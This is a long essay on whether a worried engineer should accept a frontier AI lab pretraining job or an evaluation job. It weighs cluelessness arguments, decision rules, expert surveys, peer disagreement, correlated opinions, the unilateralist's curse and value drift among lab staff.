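In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) argues that we can't compare the expected value of different strategies because we are unaware of many of their possible consequences. This difficulty goes beyond disagreement over probabilities, since many consequences haven't occurred to us at all and we know others only as vague descriptions such as "AI goes well". For example, someone who had never heard that AI might be hard to control could want AGI quickly, as a protection against other disasters. Learning about the control problem might reverse their view, and there may be more such facts that none of us has learned.

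DiGiovanni restated the argument in June 2026, in a post also called *Cluelessness*. He argues, roughly, that you can prefer one act for the good of everyone only if you expect it to have better consequences, and that you shouldn't force a best guess when your picture of those consequences is too coarse. He thinks our picture of the whole future is that coarse. If he is right, the good of everyone gives Ruth no reason to prefer either job, including the one nearer her family.

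*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues that such questions are hard but not hopeless. On this view, full cluelessness would mean that nobody could form a reasonable expectation however carefully they investigated, and it is much too early to conclude that. Other critics ask how coarse our picture of the effects must be before we should stop guessing, since we also guess about marriages and wars. The debate was still active in August, when the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) collected responses to DiGiovanni.

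His argument is strongest for people who give equal weight to everyone who will ever live. If Ruth cared mainly about people alive now and in the next few decades, she would still have to judge whether labs and governments would use extra time well, but she wouldn't need to forecast the next million years.

If the effects on the world give Ruth no guidance, then her promises, her family and her conscience should decide, and she would be wrong to let a baseless guess about those effects outweigh them. One could argue that if she is clueless she can't do better or worse, so she may as well act as if she weren't, but that is safe only if nothing besides those effects matters to her.

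### Five ways to choose

Ruth could act on her best guess. This method lets small considerations count, and nobody using it would refuse both of Elga's bets, because at least one of them has a positive expected value at any single credence. But Ruth can't really tell a credence of 49% from one of 51%, and she would take the job at 49% but refuse it at 51%. Choosing wrongly does little damage if her evidence supports a credence close to 50%. If it supports 51% and she acts on 49%, she takes a job that loses 24 lives on average. If it supports 60%, the same mistake loses 240.

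She could instead choose the option that is good on most views. The evaluator's work looks useful to people who fear AGI, and to many who want it soon but also want to know what the models can do. But the number of views depends on how she divides them, just as the chance of a red book depends on how you divide the colours. If she splits the case for speed into medicine, geopolitics and avoiding an overhang, that case gets three votes instead of one. Counting views also ignores how much is at stake on each.

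Another method is to weigh only the effects she can foresee. She could consider what she would earn, learn and give away, which she roughly knows, and set aside her effect on the timing of AGI. DiGiovanni explores a related but more careful idea in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), where "bracketing" means leaving out whatever we are clueless about. Leaving out unforeseeable effects is reasonable for the butterfly effects of catching a different train, but it is harder to defend when the omitted effect is the main reason anyone thinks her job might be dangerous.

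She might prefer reversible steps that give her information. Suppose her credence in harm is 50%, and a year at the evaluator would move it to either 40% or 60%, with equal probability. She could then join the lab only if it fell to 40%. Each later year of work would be worth 240 lives in that case and nothing otherwise, or 120 on average. If she decided today, either job would be worth zero on average, counting only effects on timing. But if the year at the evaluator moved her credence by only one point, waiting would be worth 12 lives for each later year. More evidence about AGI also sometimes leaves people less certain.

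The two jobs also differ in what she could undo. If she joins the lab, she can quit later, but she can't take back the progress she contributed. If she declines, she can probably apply again, although the labs may need fewer engineers by then. Joining would teach her a lot about the lab but much less about whether the world needs more time.

The fifth method is to follow a rule, which can draw on other people's experience and doesn't depend on her mood when the offer arrives. Burch-Brown's defence of consequentialism also supports this method if there is evidence that people who follow the rule do better. There is hardly any such evidence for jobs that might hasten AGI, because nobody has seen how AGI turns out.

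### The rule against acceleration

80,000 Hours suggests generally avoiding a job if one of its main effects would be to bring transformative AI closer. It calls this rule "pretty reasonable" while nobody knows how to build such systems safely, and thinks it applies in many cases but isn't always decisive. It makes exceptions for jobs whose risk-reducing effects probably outweigh their other effects. Whether a job qualifies depends on the role, the company, the particular research and how widely the company shares it. Some people 80,000 Hours mentions would allow no exceptions until there is a plan to make AI safe.

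The rule clearly covers Ruth's job, since the lab wants to pay her to make training faster. She could claim an exception if she thought her lab was unusually responsible and the world would be safer with it ahead. 80,000 Hours says that candidates who rely on this argument should investigate the company for themselves and trust its leaders enough to want it to succeed.

The rule doesn't solve the problem of the unknown sign, because it assumes that acceleration is usually harmful. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 30% has no reason to accept that assumption. But someone who does accept it has good reason to follow the rule even when their own job looks like an exception.

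Suppose that 100 people receive offers for capabilities jobs. Twenty of the jobs would save 1,200 lives each and the other 80 would cost 1,200 each. If everyone follows the rule and declines, the total is zero. If everyone judges their own case and is right 70% of the time, they accept 14 of the good jobs and 24 of the bad ones, for a total of

(14 − 24) × 1,200 = −12,000 lives

Judging each case works better than following the rule only if people are right more than 80% of the time, which is hard for someone who has been offered a large salary. If half of the jobs were good, any accuracy above 50% would be enough.

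### George and the weapons laboratory

Some moral reasons for refusing a job don't depend on a forecast. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who in 1973 imagined George, a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says that if George refuses, the post will certainly go to someone without such scruples, who is likely to push the research forward faster.

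If only consequences matter, George should accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would probably arrive later. Williams doubted that this was the right answer. George's opposition to the weapons is one of the commitments he has built his life around, and Williams thought that expecting him to drop it whenever other people's plans make that useful attacks his integrity. Williams also held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what others do if we refuse.

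A critic could reply that George is putting his own moral purity ahead of other people's lives, since more people may die if the other chemist takes the post. This objection is serious when the replacement would be worse, but in most jobs that is hard to know.

Williams's argument helps people who firmly oppose the labs more than it helps Ruth. Joe Rogero could use it to refuse a lab job even if the runner-up would work harder and care less about safety. George knows he opposes the weapons and is being told to weigh the consequences anyway, but Ruth doesn't know whether she opposes AGI arriving sooner, so she has no settled conviction for the job to violate.

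### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

In his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Jonathan Glover imagined 100 hungry bandits who come upon 100 villagers, each with a bowl of 100 beans. If every bandit eats one villager's lunch, each has plainly harmed somebody. If every bandit instead takes one bean from each bowl, all the villagers still go hungry, but each bandit could claim to have made no difference because no villager could notice the loss of one bean. Glover concluded that we should divide the total harm among the people who cause it, even when each share is too small to notice.

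Nobody would notice AGI arriving 8 minutes sooner, just as no villager would notice one missing bean in Glover's example. But the job still contributes its share of a large effect, and the figure of 1,200 lives comes from that share. Glover's example doesn't address the separate excuse that somebody else would do the work. If another bandit were waiting to take any bean that was left, the villagers would be just as hungry when one of the 100 held back.

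William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, applied this kind of replaceability to career choice in a 2014 paper. He argued that people who want to help others may do more good by taking a lucrative, even morally controversial, job and donating much of their pay than by working for a charity. The employer would otherwise hire someone who gave less, so the donations are mostly extra, while much of the harm would happen anyway. In 2017, he and Benjamin Todd, another co-founder, advised against taking seriously harmful jobs in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem larger than the harm.

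His original argument supports Ruth's job only if her replacement would do nearly all of the same work. The labour-market evidence discussed earlier suggests that a good part of her work would not otherwise be done. The money she might give away is also small compared with the timing effect (22 lives versus up to 240).

### Complicity, and what would happen if everyone refused

Complicity means knowingly contributing to other people's wrongdoing. A getaway driver shares the blame for a robbery even if the robbers could easily have found another driver. Ruth would be complicit only if the lab were doing something wrong, and that may not depend on whether an earlier AGI is better on average. If a company exposes everyone to a 10% chance of death without their agreement, it may wrong them even if no one dies. Ruth could object to that without knowing how good or bad it would be for AGI to arrive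 a day earlier.

Someone who wants AGI soon can reply that nobody has asked people with incurable diseases whether they agree to wait. Most people think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to rescue them, so complicity will matter more to them than to those who see no difference. Complicity also comes in degrees. An engineer who speeds up the riskiest part of the work is more involved than someone who runs the payroll, and an employee who guards the model weights is at least trying to reduce the danger.

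People also ask what would happen if everyone in the same position made the same choice. Suppose the field has 5,000 researchers, 1,000 of them share Ruth's worries, and each of those 1,000 would bring AGI forward by 8 minutes a year. If they all refused, AGI would arrive about five and a half days later for each year they didn't work. The stake would be 1.2 million lives, compared with 1,200 for one researcher. This is a good answer to the objection that a single job is too small to matter.

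Imagining that everyone in the same position makes the same choice multiplies the good and the harm equally, so it can't show which is larger. If only the worried people refused, the labs would be left to those who see little danger, which could make matters worse. A refusal that 1,000 people announced together might persuade a government to act, which 1,000 private refusals would not. Someone considering a joint refusal would then have to ask whether other people are actually going to join.

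### What each method tells Ruth

Suppose Ruth's credence in harm ranges from 40% to 60%, and she would say 52% if she had to give one number. At the lab, she would donate enough of her higher pay to save 22 people. She guesses that the foreseeable effects of her work at the evaluator would save 10. These figures are invented, and a real candidate should try several sets.

| Method | Advice | What could change it |
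|---|---|---|
| Best guess | Evaluator: the lab job costs 26 lives on average | A credence in harm below 50.5% |
| Maximality rule | Either job | A narrower range entirely on one side of 50.5% |
| Worst expected value | Evaluator: +10 against −218 | Treating the lab job as the starting point |
| Good on most views | Probably the evaluator | Dividing the views differently |
| Foreseeable effects only | Lab: 22 lives against 10 | A smaller donation, or more useful work at the evaluator |
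| Reversible steps | Evaluator first | A strong reason to think the lab won't make another offer |
| Rule against acceleration | Evaluator | Good evidence that this lab is an exception |
| Integrity | No clear advice | A settled conviction that the work is wrong |
| Complicity | Evaluator, if the lab wrongs people by endangering them | Thinking that delay wrongs the sick just as much |

The evaluator appears most often, but these results aren't independent, because the worst-case method, the preference for reversible steps and the rule against acceleration all treat staying out of the lab as the safe choice. Someone who thinks each day's delay is a disaster for the sick would reject all three for the same reason.

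Ruth's second offer also makes refusing much easier. If her only alternative were her old job at the cloud company, she might still help supply AI developers with computing power. Turning down the lab would then avoid less of what worries her, and she would give up the donation without gaining the evaluator's work.

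## How far should other people's opinions change one's mind?

Ruth's figure of 52% is only her own guess, and she has never worked at a frontier lab. Plenty of people who have worked at one faced the same decision, and some have explained their reasons in public. She can't simply follow them, because they disagree. She also can't treat each opinion as independent evidence, since many of these people know one another and read the same reports.

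### Eleven anonymous experts

80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether somebody who wants to reduce the risks of AI should take a role that advances its capabilities. It chose the people it thought would know most about the question, and it knew they had a range of views. Eleven replied (Experts 1 to 11), and it published their answers without names. Expert 11 mentions GPT-4 as a model that OpenAI had yet to release, so the answers probably date from before March 2023. Some of the experts may have changed their minds since then.

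80,000 Hours didn't count votes, and several answers are hard to classify. One reasonable reading is:

| Position on taking such a role | Experts |
|---|---|
| Opposed | 3, 5, 9 |
| Sceptical by default | 7 |
| Depends on the case | 4, 6 |
| Open to it, under conditions | 1, 2, 8, 10, 11 |

Another reader could classify several of these experts differently, because Experts 3 and 5 allow some exceptions and Expert 2 defends only safety research that also advances capabilities. Expert 2's example is amplification, in which people use AI assistants to produce better answers than they could alone and then train a new model on those answers.

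Answers from the 11 people who didn't reply could also change the result. Seven of the 11 who did reply were open to such roles, counting case-by-case answers as open. The total would be 7 of 22 if the other 11 were all opposed, and 18 of 22 if they were all open. 80,000 Hours says the replies probably represent the range of views in the wider group, but they may not represent the proportions.

Even all 22 would have covered only part of the debate. The survey was about how to reduce AI risk, so there was little reason to include people who think the risk is small. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly to improve medicine and living standards, and a "tech right" that also wants the United States to beat China. One of its examples is the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks fears about existential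 risk are overblown and would presumably tell Ruth to take the job.

### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours used the survey, and later two follow-up surveys, in its review of jobs at frontier companies, which it published in June 2023 and substantially updated in August 2024. Its recommendation is "it's complicated".

The review became slightly less favourable between the two versions. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, a copy of the earlier version, says many roles have high potential to reduce risk, while the 2024 version says some do.

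The review's overall verdict, "It's complicated", covers every kind of lab job, including safety and security. The review is blunter about jobs like Ruth's, whose main effect is to help the company succeed. It recommends avoiding them unless you trust the company's leaders and structures enough to "feel awesome" about them being a force for good. The overall verdict is therefore the wrong part to quote in defense of a pretraining job.

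80,000 Hours has made small additions since 2024 but hasn't announced a new verdict. Its other advice became much more urgent in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026), Wiblin told lab staff in October to check whether their current project was their best chance to delay recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) or stop it from going badly, and to move immediately if it wasn't.

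On 30 November, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez (2026) asked listeners who could work on AI safety to make a plan that week. She reported that Claire Zabel, of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks most people should influence AI companies, influence policy that can move fast, or do safety research that produces results quickly. Zabel thinks people can influence the companies as employees or from outside, and that those already at a frontier company may do more good by how they use their voice than by anything else they do there.

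None of this gives Ruth a reason to make training faster. If Zabel is right, a lab job is valuable mostly for the influence it gives, and Ruth would have to judge whether a new pretraining engineer gets enough of it.

### How much should a disagreement move you?

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of Ruth's problem, in which two people with the same evidence and equal ability reach different answers. They call such people epistemic peers. In David Christensen's 2007 example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should consider the two answers about equally likely, because neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake.

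This is the equal-weight view, which Adam Elga also defended in 2007. If Ruth puts the chance that an earlier AGI is harmful at 52%, and a peer says 70%, the simplest version would move both to 61%. There are exceptions. If the friend at the restaurant says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, you can be confident that the friend has made a mistake.

Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance of harm. Ruth reads it carefully and says 30%, while her friend misreads it and says 70%. If both move to 50%, Ruth's good reasoning has counted for no more than her friend's mistake. Kelly thinks the original evidence still matters after they learn that they disagree, so Ruth should move less than her friend. He accepts that the opinions of many people who reached the same answer independently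 can outweigh one person's reading of the evidence.

Kelly is right that good reasoning is still good when somebody disagrees. But Ruth can't tell whether she is the careful reader or the careless one, because she would feel careful either way. Kelly's view describes what the better reasoner is entitled to believe, while the equal-weight view is easier to follow if you don't know who the better reasoner is.

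Elga noticed that his view requires people to change their minds less in messy disputes. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither thinks the other is equally likely to be right. Ruth is in a similar position with Joe Rogero, who says in *Several promising software engineers have asked me* that he always advises against working at frontier labs. If she disagrees with him about alignment, about whether any lab can be careful and about what employees can change, she may not think he is as likely as she is to be right.

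This could become an excuse to ignore everyone outside one's own camp. To avoid that, Christensen proposes judging the other person without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Ruth can ask how much Rogero knows about the labs and how long he has thought about the question, but she can't trust him less because he reached an answer she thinks is wrong.

A famous theorem seems to rule out such disagreements altogether. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two people can't knowingly "agree to disagree" about the probability of an event if three things are true:

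- They started with the same probabilities, before either of them had any evidence.
- They both update those probabilities perfectly when they learn something.
- Each one's current estimate is common knowledge, so that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Ruth and her friend don't have to show each other their evidence. If Ruth has seen a worrying internal report and stays at 80% after her friend says 20%, he can infer that she knows something important and should raise his estimate. She can infer something from how far he raises it, and if they keep exchanging estimates, they will end up at the same number.

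Ruth and Rogero meet none of these conditions. They began with different assumptions about technology and companies, neither is a perfect reasoner, and they have never met, so the theorem doesn't show that one of them is being unreasonable. It is still useful to Ruth when a conversation stalls, because it prompts her to ask whether the other person has seen evidence that she hasn't or started from a different assumption. She should move towards their view if they have seen such evidence, but an unexplained starting assumption gives her much less reason to.

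### Eleven opinions that count as fewer than two

Once Ruth consults more than one person, she needs to know how much their opinions overlap. Suppose she starts at even odds on whether such a job does more good than harm, and treats each expert's opinion as worth 2 to 1. That means an expert is twice as likely to favour such jobs if they really are good as if they are bad, which is true of someone who gets questions like this right two times in three. If seven experts are in favour and four are against, the odds become

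2^7 / 2^4 = 2^3 = 8 to 1

or 89%. That would be a strong result for a survey of 11 people, but it is only correct if their errors are independent.

They almost certainly aren't. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ (rho), then *n* opinions carry about as much weight as this number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Eleven opinions with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 11/6, or about 1.8, independent opinions. Each opinion therefore gets a sixth of its original weight, and a lead of three opinions shrinks to half an opinion. The odds fall to 2^0.5, or about 1.4 to 1, and the probability falls from 89% to 59%.

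This discount is a rough heuristic. The formula is exact for an average of equally correlated measurements, but it may not hold for yes-or-no opinions, and nobody has measured the correlation between these experts. 2 to 1 may also be too high, since none of them has ever found out whether such advice was right. At 1.2 to 1, the same split gives 63% without the discount and 52% with it.

More opinions of the same kind would hardly help. If people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand opinions carry only about as much weight as two independent ones. If all 22 people had replied to the survey, their opinions would have carried the weight of 1.9 independent ones instead of 1.8. But five people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 carry the weight of 2.8. Ruth would therefore learn more from five people with little in common than from 11 who move in the same circles.

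The opinions of people who advise on AI careers are probably highly correlated. Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Carlsmith worked at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, before he joined Anthropic. 80,000 Hours discloses its own connections, and none of this shows that anyone is insincere, but Ruth shouldn't count the three organisations as independent sources.

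People also react to the same news. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people revised their AI timelines in November 2026 after METR reported on research at Anthropic. He complains that they should have done so months earlier, because the labs had already described how fast they were moving. If five of Ruth's friends told her that month that AGI had suddenly come closer, all five may have been reacting to that one report.

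Agreement between people at several companies can also be misleading. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours told Qureshi (2026) that people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all felt that AI tools were doing more and more of their research autonomously. Their agreement is some evidence, because they have seen different internal systems. But it is weaker evidence than agreement between three unconnected sources, because they work on similar models, read the same papers and sometimes change employers.

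### The same experts on different questions

The seven-to-four split also depends on which question you use to sort the 11 replies. The table below shows the general count and two others, which also reflect only one reading of the replies.

| Question | Yes | No | Mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a capabilities role be right for someone who wants to reduce AI risk? | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Would Ruth's pretraining job be right? | 4 | 6 | 1 |
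| Taken by itself, is it bad to bring AGI forward? | 8 | 1 | 2 |

The general count would have encouraged Ruth, but counting the same replies for her own job discourages her from taking it. Experts 6 and 11 move to "no" because the job removes a bottleneck to AGI and wouldn't let her build trust between labs. Expert 2 doesn't discuss this kind of work. Experts 1, 4, 8 and 10 remain in favour, though Experts 1 and 4 mostly have in mind people who are building skills. With the same 2 to 1 weights, the chance that the job is good falls to 20%, or to 44% after the discount for correlation.

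More surprisingly, eight of the 11 experts lean towards thinking that acceleration is bad (last row), including several who are open to capabilities jobs. Expert 10, for instance, thinks that it is bad but that one engineer's share is small and easy to outweigh. So these experts disagree more about the size of one person's effect and what else that person can do than about *v*, the value of each day.

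When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that his colleagues understood the stakes but were locked in a race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026) also quotes Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment research at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company was trying its best but had no plan to align superintelligence. He thinks the risk from present models is low.

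The two people Ruth asked mostly agree about the danger. They differ on whether a worried person does more good by staying in the AI race or leaving it, and she could investigate that question directly. If she had asked them only whether she should work at Anthropic, she would probably have heard one no and one yes, and might have concluded that they disagreed about the danger.

### The unilateralist's curse

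In a 2016 paper, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described another reason not to rely on one's own judgement, which they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one member of a well-meaning group can do something that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member honestly estimates whether it would do good. Even if most of them correctly judge that it wouldn't, the person who most overestimates its value goes ahead.

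Suppose that launching a certain AI system has a true value of −1, and that each lab estimates this value with an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A lab thinks the launch is good if its error is above +1, which happens 31% of the time. If five labs could each launch such a system and judged it independently, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.69^5 ≈ 84%

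Expert 3 has this danger in mind when warning that the "most erroneously optimistic" team will decide everyone's fate.

Using the same numbers, suppose 1,000 people have offers of jobs at a lab that are each worth −1 to the world. If they all decide alone, about 310 judge the job to be good and accept. If each instead averages five independent estimates, the standard deviation of the error falls from 2 to 2/√5, or about 0.9, and only about 130 accept. If the five estimates have a correlation of 0.5, though, about 260 still accept.

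The people who accept also aren't a typical sample. On average, the 310 who accepted after deciding alone believe their job is worth +1.3, while the 690 who declined think it would have been worth −2. Someone who asks only employees will therefore hear that the work is good, even if they are all honest and most people who considered the job thought it harmful. Asking only those who declined would make the work seem twice as bad as it is.

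Joining a lab differs from the original problem in several ways. One optimistic scientist can publish a dangerous discovery for everybody, but one optimistic engineer adds only a little progress, so each mistaken recruit does a little harm and none decides the outcome alone. Ruth also can't join unless the lab makes her an offer. If she declines, it may hire someone who never worried about the risks, whereas a scientist who keeps a discovery secret isn't automatically replaced by another who publishes it. Jobs also differ in value, and Ruth may know things about her own abilities that other people's estimates leave out.

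People can also make the opposite mistake and turn down a job worth taking. If the jobs were worth +1, 31% of people deciding alone would wrongly turn them down, and averaging five independent estimates would cut that to 13%. So the curse isn't a reason to refuse a lab job whenever somebody objects to it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg advised people to give some weight to what the rest of the group thinks before acting alone, and Ruth can do that whichever way she is leaning.

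### A procedure for asking

A candidate with a few weeks to answer an offer could proceed as follows:

1. Write down an estimate for each link between the job and its effects before talking to anybody, with a sentence on why. Once Ruth has heard a confident expert say 80%, she can't find out what she would have thought without them.
2. Ask people inside the lab, people outside it and people who have left. Five or six are enough if they don't all know each other, and at least one should belong to a camp that she finds uncongenial.
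3. Ask about particular links, and what evidence each person has. Leave "Should I take it?" until the end, or leave it out.
4. Allow for how each person came to hold the opinion, including what they are paid and what they are free to say.
5. Write down what changed and which fact or argument changed it.

Different people know about different links:

| Question | Who is well placed to answer | What might bias them |
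|---|---|---|
| How much faster would Ruth make training? | The team's manager, and engineers who have left the team | The manager wants to fill the post |
| How quickly do rivals pick up the lab's methods? | Engineers who have moved between labs | They may owe secrecy to both employers |
| Would labs and governments use extra time well? | Evaluators, safety researchers and officials | Their own work is worth more if the answer is yes |
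| Would an earlier AGI do more good than harm? | Nobody has a track record, so ask across camps | Money, friends, age, health and temperament |

The opinions of people who have worked on both sides are especially useful. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced that he would soon join METR, which does the kind of work that Ruth's other offer involves. He argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and he thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. He timed the post in response to Coxon's resignation three days earlier, so their two warnings aren't entirely separate evidence.

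People who have left are a biased sample as well. Those who resign in protest write about it, while those who leave contentedly to start a company usually don't. Outside critics chose not to join, and some have careers that depend on the labs being dangerous. Many current staff hold shares in their company. 80,000 Hours says most staff will be honest about the good they think they do, but warns that companies tend to employ people who believe in their decisions.

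Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve extra weight. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is stronger evidence for Ruth than the same claim from a rival would be. Nolan (2026) makes a similar point about Coxon's departure in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Others had resigned with such warnings before, but this time important people still working at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's view.

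Silence is harder to interpret. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements that forbade them to criticise the company or to mention that the agreements existed. A candidate who asked a former employee whether they were free to talk might not have got a true answer. OpenAI ended the practice after a public outcry, but 80,000 Hours complained in November 2026 of "fresh clauses gagging staff" in the industry. Carlsmith disclosed that he had shown his post about joining Anthropic to the company's communications staff before publishing it, so readers can take that into account.

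80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* invites people who work at a frontier company, or expect to soon, to talk to the organisation's advisers. These advisers know the field well and could introduce Ruth to people she would otherwise struggle to reach. But she should count their opinion and the organisation's published review as roughly one source.

Suppose Ruth follows this procedure and talks to five people. Her prospective manager says the post has been open for eight months, so she raises *r*, the share of her work that nobody else would do, from 0.6 to 0.8. The five people put the chance that an earlier AGI is harmful at 35, 40, 60, 70 and 75%. Averaging these with her own 52% gives 55%. She then sees from her notes that the three highest estimates rest on the same METR report. If she counts them as a single opinion of 68%, the average falls to 49%.

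Her earlier figures favoured the evaluator if her best guess was above 50.5% and the lab if it was below. Whether she counts three of her contacts as three people or as one would therefore decide which job she takes, which is a good sign that the average is too fragile to act on. The right count is somewhere between one and three, because the three read the same report but still used their own judgement. Her range of 40 to 60% should stay about where it was. She did learn from the conversations that her effect on progress would be about a third larger than she had thought, whether that effect turned out to be good or bad.

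### When everyone makes the same mistake

Asking for other people's opinions might only spread a shared mistake. If Ruth adopts her friends' mistaken opinion and the next candidate then consults her, the error looks like the considered view of a growing number of people.

The worry is justified, because averaging reduces the errors that differ from person to person but leaves the errors that everyone shares. In the earlier example of a job worth −1, everybody in Ruth's circle might overestimate such jobs by 1.5 because they all trust the same misleading source. Someone deciding alone would then wrongly accept the job 60% of the time. Someone who averages five opinions would wrongly accept it 71% of the time, because averaging reduces the individual errors that sometimes offset the shared one. If the shared error were equally likely to be an underestimate of the same size, about 35% of decisions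 would be wrong with or without averaging.

This has happened to AI career advice. In 2024, 80,000 Hours ranked scaling above post-training, a view that was widely shared at the time but that later progress undermined. A candidate who checked the ranking with ten people in the field would probably have heard all ten agree with it, and would have accepted a post-training job with a clear conscience.

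Deciding alone wouldn't have protected that candidate, who would have read the same articles as everyone else. Asking people for evidence rather than opinions might have helped. Somebody running reinforcement learning experiments at the time could have said how quickly the results were improving, even if they shared the general view of post-training.

Ruth can also avoid passing on a shared mistake. When the next candidate asks what she thinks, she can give the estimate she wrote down before she talked to anyone, then say how much other people's opinions changed it. If she gives only her revised estimate, the candidate will count the opinions of Ruth's friends again without knowing it.

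## How does the job change one's judgement, and when should one leave?

If Ruth takes the lab job, she will have to keep deciding whether to stay, and the job may change how she judges that. Value drift is a change in someone's values or beliefs caused by their surroundings rather than by reasons they would have accepted beforehand. Two respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey warn about it. Expert 4 imagines someone who joins a lab to learn machine learning, befriends AI researchers, comes to admire the systems they build, and ends up saying that AI risk is overblown, without hearing an argument that would have persuaded them at the start. Expert 1 says that people at capabilities labs tend to hold or develop the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and guesses that this is largely due to social conformity and motivated reasoning.

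This could happen to Ruth in several ways. Most of the people she ate lunch with would think the work was worth doing. Promotions would give her a status that she would lose by leaving, and her shares would be worth more if the lab did well. Because of secrecy, she could discuss the most important facts only with colleagues, and she could easily dismiss a critic as someone who hadn't seen the data. Each year in the job would make it more painful to conclude that she had done harm.

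Expert 1 also describes a more mundane danger. Someone takes a capabilities job intending to move into safety later, finds it comfortable, keeps getting promoted, and never moves, even though their views haven't changed.

### What experiments have found

Both experts are giving opinions from experience. The best experimental evidence comes from people who judged the same facts while having different interests.

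In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people documents from a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 of real money, and both lost money if they delayed. If they failed to agree, the case was decided by the award of a real judge who had read the same documents. Before negotiating, each privately guessed that award and earned a bonus if the guess was within $5,000.

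When people knew their role before reading the documents, the motorcyclists' guesses were $18,555 higher than the drivers' on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their role only after reading, the gap was $6,936, and 6% of pairs failed to settle. The bonus gave them a reason to be honest, so the motorcyclists probably believed their high guesses. Knowing their side seems to have changed how they took in the evidence.

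Telling people about the bias made them expect it in their opponent but didn't change their own guesses. In the experiment where people also had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

*Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, a 2010 paper by Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman, studied a conflict of interest closer to Ruth's. Participants read about a company for sale, and some acted as auditor for the buyer or the seller. The auditors gave a public valuation and then a private estimate, and they were paid more if the private estimate was close to the view of impartial experts. Even the private estimates leaned towards the client. In a 2002 article, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore reported that in an experiment of this kind the sellers' auditors valued the company about 30% higher than the buyers' auditors did.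 The three researchers also asked 139 professional auditors to judge some ambiguous accounts. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor.

The idea that people come to believe in their work because they need to has less support. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (not the Carlsmith who joined Anthropic) had students do an hour of dull tasks and then tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. Students who received $1 for saying so later rated the tasks 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, while those who received $20 rated them −0.05. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, so only the badly paid students had to persuade themselves that they had told the truth. If that is right, a huge salary might protect Ruth, because she could admit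 to herself that she was there for the money. But in a study published in 2024, 39 laboratories repeated a related experiment and didn't find the effect this explanation predicts.

These experiments were all short, and most participants had little at stake. The results make it very plausible that Ruth would read ambiguous evidence in her lab's favour, but they are a much weaker guide to whether her values would change over several years.

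### Signs of drift at the labs

Public statements from Anthropic don't fit Expert 1's description well. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team there, wrote in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reports. If working at a lab always convinced people that alignment was easy, senior staff should be the least concerned. But Anthropic hires people who already worry, and those who stop worrying have little reason to say so publicly. The models have also become more alarming since Expert 1 wrote.

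In a subtler kind of drift, people may still fear AI but draw different conclusions from that fear. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes something like this. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, did reinforcement learning research, and eventually led an internal research infrastructure team, so his job is one of the closest to Ruth's that anyone has written about. He left around the end of August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

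He still thinks that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that it hires altruistic people, but he thinks the problem starts with those good intentions. Someone who believes Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can then justify compromises on safety that serve that goal. He says the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing it forward as desirable.

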